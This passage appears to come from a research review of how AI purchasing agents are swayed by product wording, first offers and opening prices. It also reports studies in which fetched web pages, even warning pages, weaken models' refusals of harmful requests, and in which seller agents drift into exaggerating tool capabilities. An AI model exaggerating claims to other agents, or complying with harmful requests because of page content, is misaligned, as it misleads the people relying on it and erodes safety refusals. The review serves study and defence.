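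The favoured product came first in half the trials, so that any preference for the first option would cancel out. At equal prices, each of six kinds of sentence led the agent to choose the favoured product at least 95% of the time, but the premium each was worth ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. One of the largest premiums came from two wordings of the same fact, with one listing saying that nine out of ten buyers keep the product and the other that one in ten returns it. An agent has no reason to pay more for the first wording. A claim that 10,000 customers chose a product, by contrast, would be evidence if it were true, but the agent has only the seller's word for it.

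More reasoning doesn't reliably protect agents from such influence. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models used a shop's graphical interface to choose between products they would otherwise have picked equally often. They chose a preselected option 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% of the time with a lot of reasoning. For a product with a social endorsement, the rate rose from 96% to 98%. Reasoning may give an agent more chance to question a default, but also to find reasons to trust other customers.

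Sellers can use agents to find wording that makes buying agents more likely to choose their product. Allouah and colleagues gave a model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. That product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no detectable effect, while a few raised market share by more than 20 points.

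Agents that write tool descriptions can come to exaggerate if no rule forbids it. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents repeatedly rewrote descriptions of real software tools, and buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions mentioned neither rivals nor honesty. With all five seller models, the sellers came to promise more kinds of data than the original vendors had promised. A buyer that believed a false promise could end up with its question unanswered. Letting buyers test a tool before choosing would show how much of this problem comes from their relying on descriptions alone.

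### Taking the first offer

When sellers can answer questions and make offers, how fast they respond may matter more than how they word their replies. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents contacted agents for restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for first offers, choosing the first contractor's offer in 60% of runs and the third in 13%.

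Position in the list of search results had much less influence. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses almost equally often, although a small Qwen model chose the third in 57% to 67% of runs. Agents can compare everything on a list at once, but offers arrive over time. An agent that accepts the first offer never sees the others, so the preference for first offers may come from stopping early rather than from giving extra weight to what it read first.

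Stopping early is reasonable if the first offer is acceptable and the others are no better, but it costs money when prices vary. If three suitable offers are each equally likely to be anywhere between \$10 and \$14, the first costs \$12 on average and the cheapest costs \$11. Bansal and colleagues warn that sellers would compete on speed instead of price or quality. Researchers could test agents' willingness to wait directly by making the later offers better by known amounts and measuring how large the difference must be before agents wait.

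More search results also led to worse purchases. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value as zero if any required item or feature was missing. When the first search returned 100 restaurants instead of three, the total score fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. The researchers suggest that unsuitable businesses crowded the context and made early offers worse.

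An opening price can influence a bargaining agent even when the agent doesn't accept it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* describes simulated sales of a camera in which a higher opening price from the seller generally led to a higher final price. The average final price was lowest when the buyer made the first offer. A buyer may be able to infer something from the seller's opening price about what the seller will accept, but the seller chooses that price and has an obvious reason to start high.

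### Pages that weaken refusals

A page can also change which requests a model complies with, even if the page's author didn't intend that. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied this in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, using a framework called AgentREVEAL. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real, unaltered web pages and tested eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Granite, Llama and Phi families. Another model scored each response from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

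AgentREVEAL varies both how the page reaches the model and what the page is like. The first part of the comparison changes only the delivery. The final row of the table uses pages on unrelated topics.

| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with the page's text pasted in | 2.47 |
| A message to fetch the page, then the request in a second message | 2.44 |
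| One message asking it to fetch the page and carry out the request | 2.66 |
| The same single message, with an unrelated page | 1.72 |

The share of responses scoring at least 3 rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% with the single message. Most of the increase also occurred when the page's text was supplied without a tool call, so the text matters more than how it arrives. Joining the fetch and the request added another 0.22 points over separating them, and seven of the eight models showed this difference.

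Nawal and colleagues attribute the effect to commitment, meaning that a model becomes less likely to refuse a harmful request once it has started on it by fetching a page. A second message might also help just by giving the model another chance to refuse. To check this, they tested six models with a harmless exchange added before the single message. This lowered harmfulness by 0.10, while separating the two steps lowered it by 0.29 in the same test, so an extra turn explains at most part of the benefit. Separation didn't make the agents less useful, and it raised accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%.

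The average was 2.91 with pages that helped with the harmful request, but even with pages that argued or warned against it, the average was 2.25, compared with 1.80 with no page. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write a false claim of genocide into an encyclopedia article, then wrote the passage after fetching a fact-check that refuted the claim.

The average size of this effect is uncertain. Nawal and colleagues describe it as a 25% increase, but a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1. The difference of 0.45 points also conflicts with their confidence intervals. For Qwen2.5-32B, the averages imply an increase of 0.18, but the interval runs from −0.38 to 0.01. The increases implied for the other three Qwen models also fall outside their intervals. The midpoints of all eight intervals average about 0.26. The averages and intervals may cover different requests. Either way,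 the effect varies a lot between models, and Gemma showed no increase.

A more harmful answer could come from a weaker tendency to refuse or from new knowledge in the page. To separate these causes, the researchers measured how likely two Qwen models were to begin with words typical of a refusal. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the probability was 83% without a page, 18% with a warning page, 65% when the page's harmful terms were replaced but its warnings kept, and 77% with an unrelated page. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the probabilities in the same order were 92%, 30%, 81% and 79%. Mentioning the harmful topic evidently made the models less likely to refuse, even when the page warned against it.

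The researchers chose these cases because the warning page had raised harmfulness, so the size of the drop isn't typical. But the harmful content seems to have come mostly from the models. Where warning pages raised harmfulness, the pages scored about 2 for harmfulness and the answers scored above 4. Harmfulness was also greater for requests that a model could already fulfil once the researchers had removed its tendency to refuse. Pages that actively help with a request may also add knowledge, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects for those pages.

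Models with stronger safety training changed much less. Warning pages raised harmfulness by 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, and by 0.39 and 0.61 in two Gemini models. These figures exclude requests for copyrighted text, where warning pages often made the models refuse more. Five of six closed models were more harmful when the fetch and the request were joined, but DeepSeek-V3 was more harmful when they were separate. A developer would therefore need to test the separation on the model they use.
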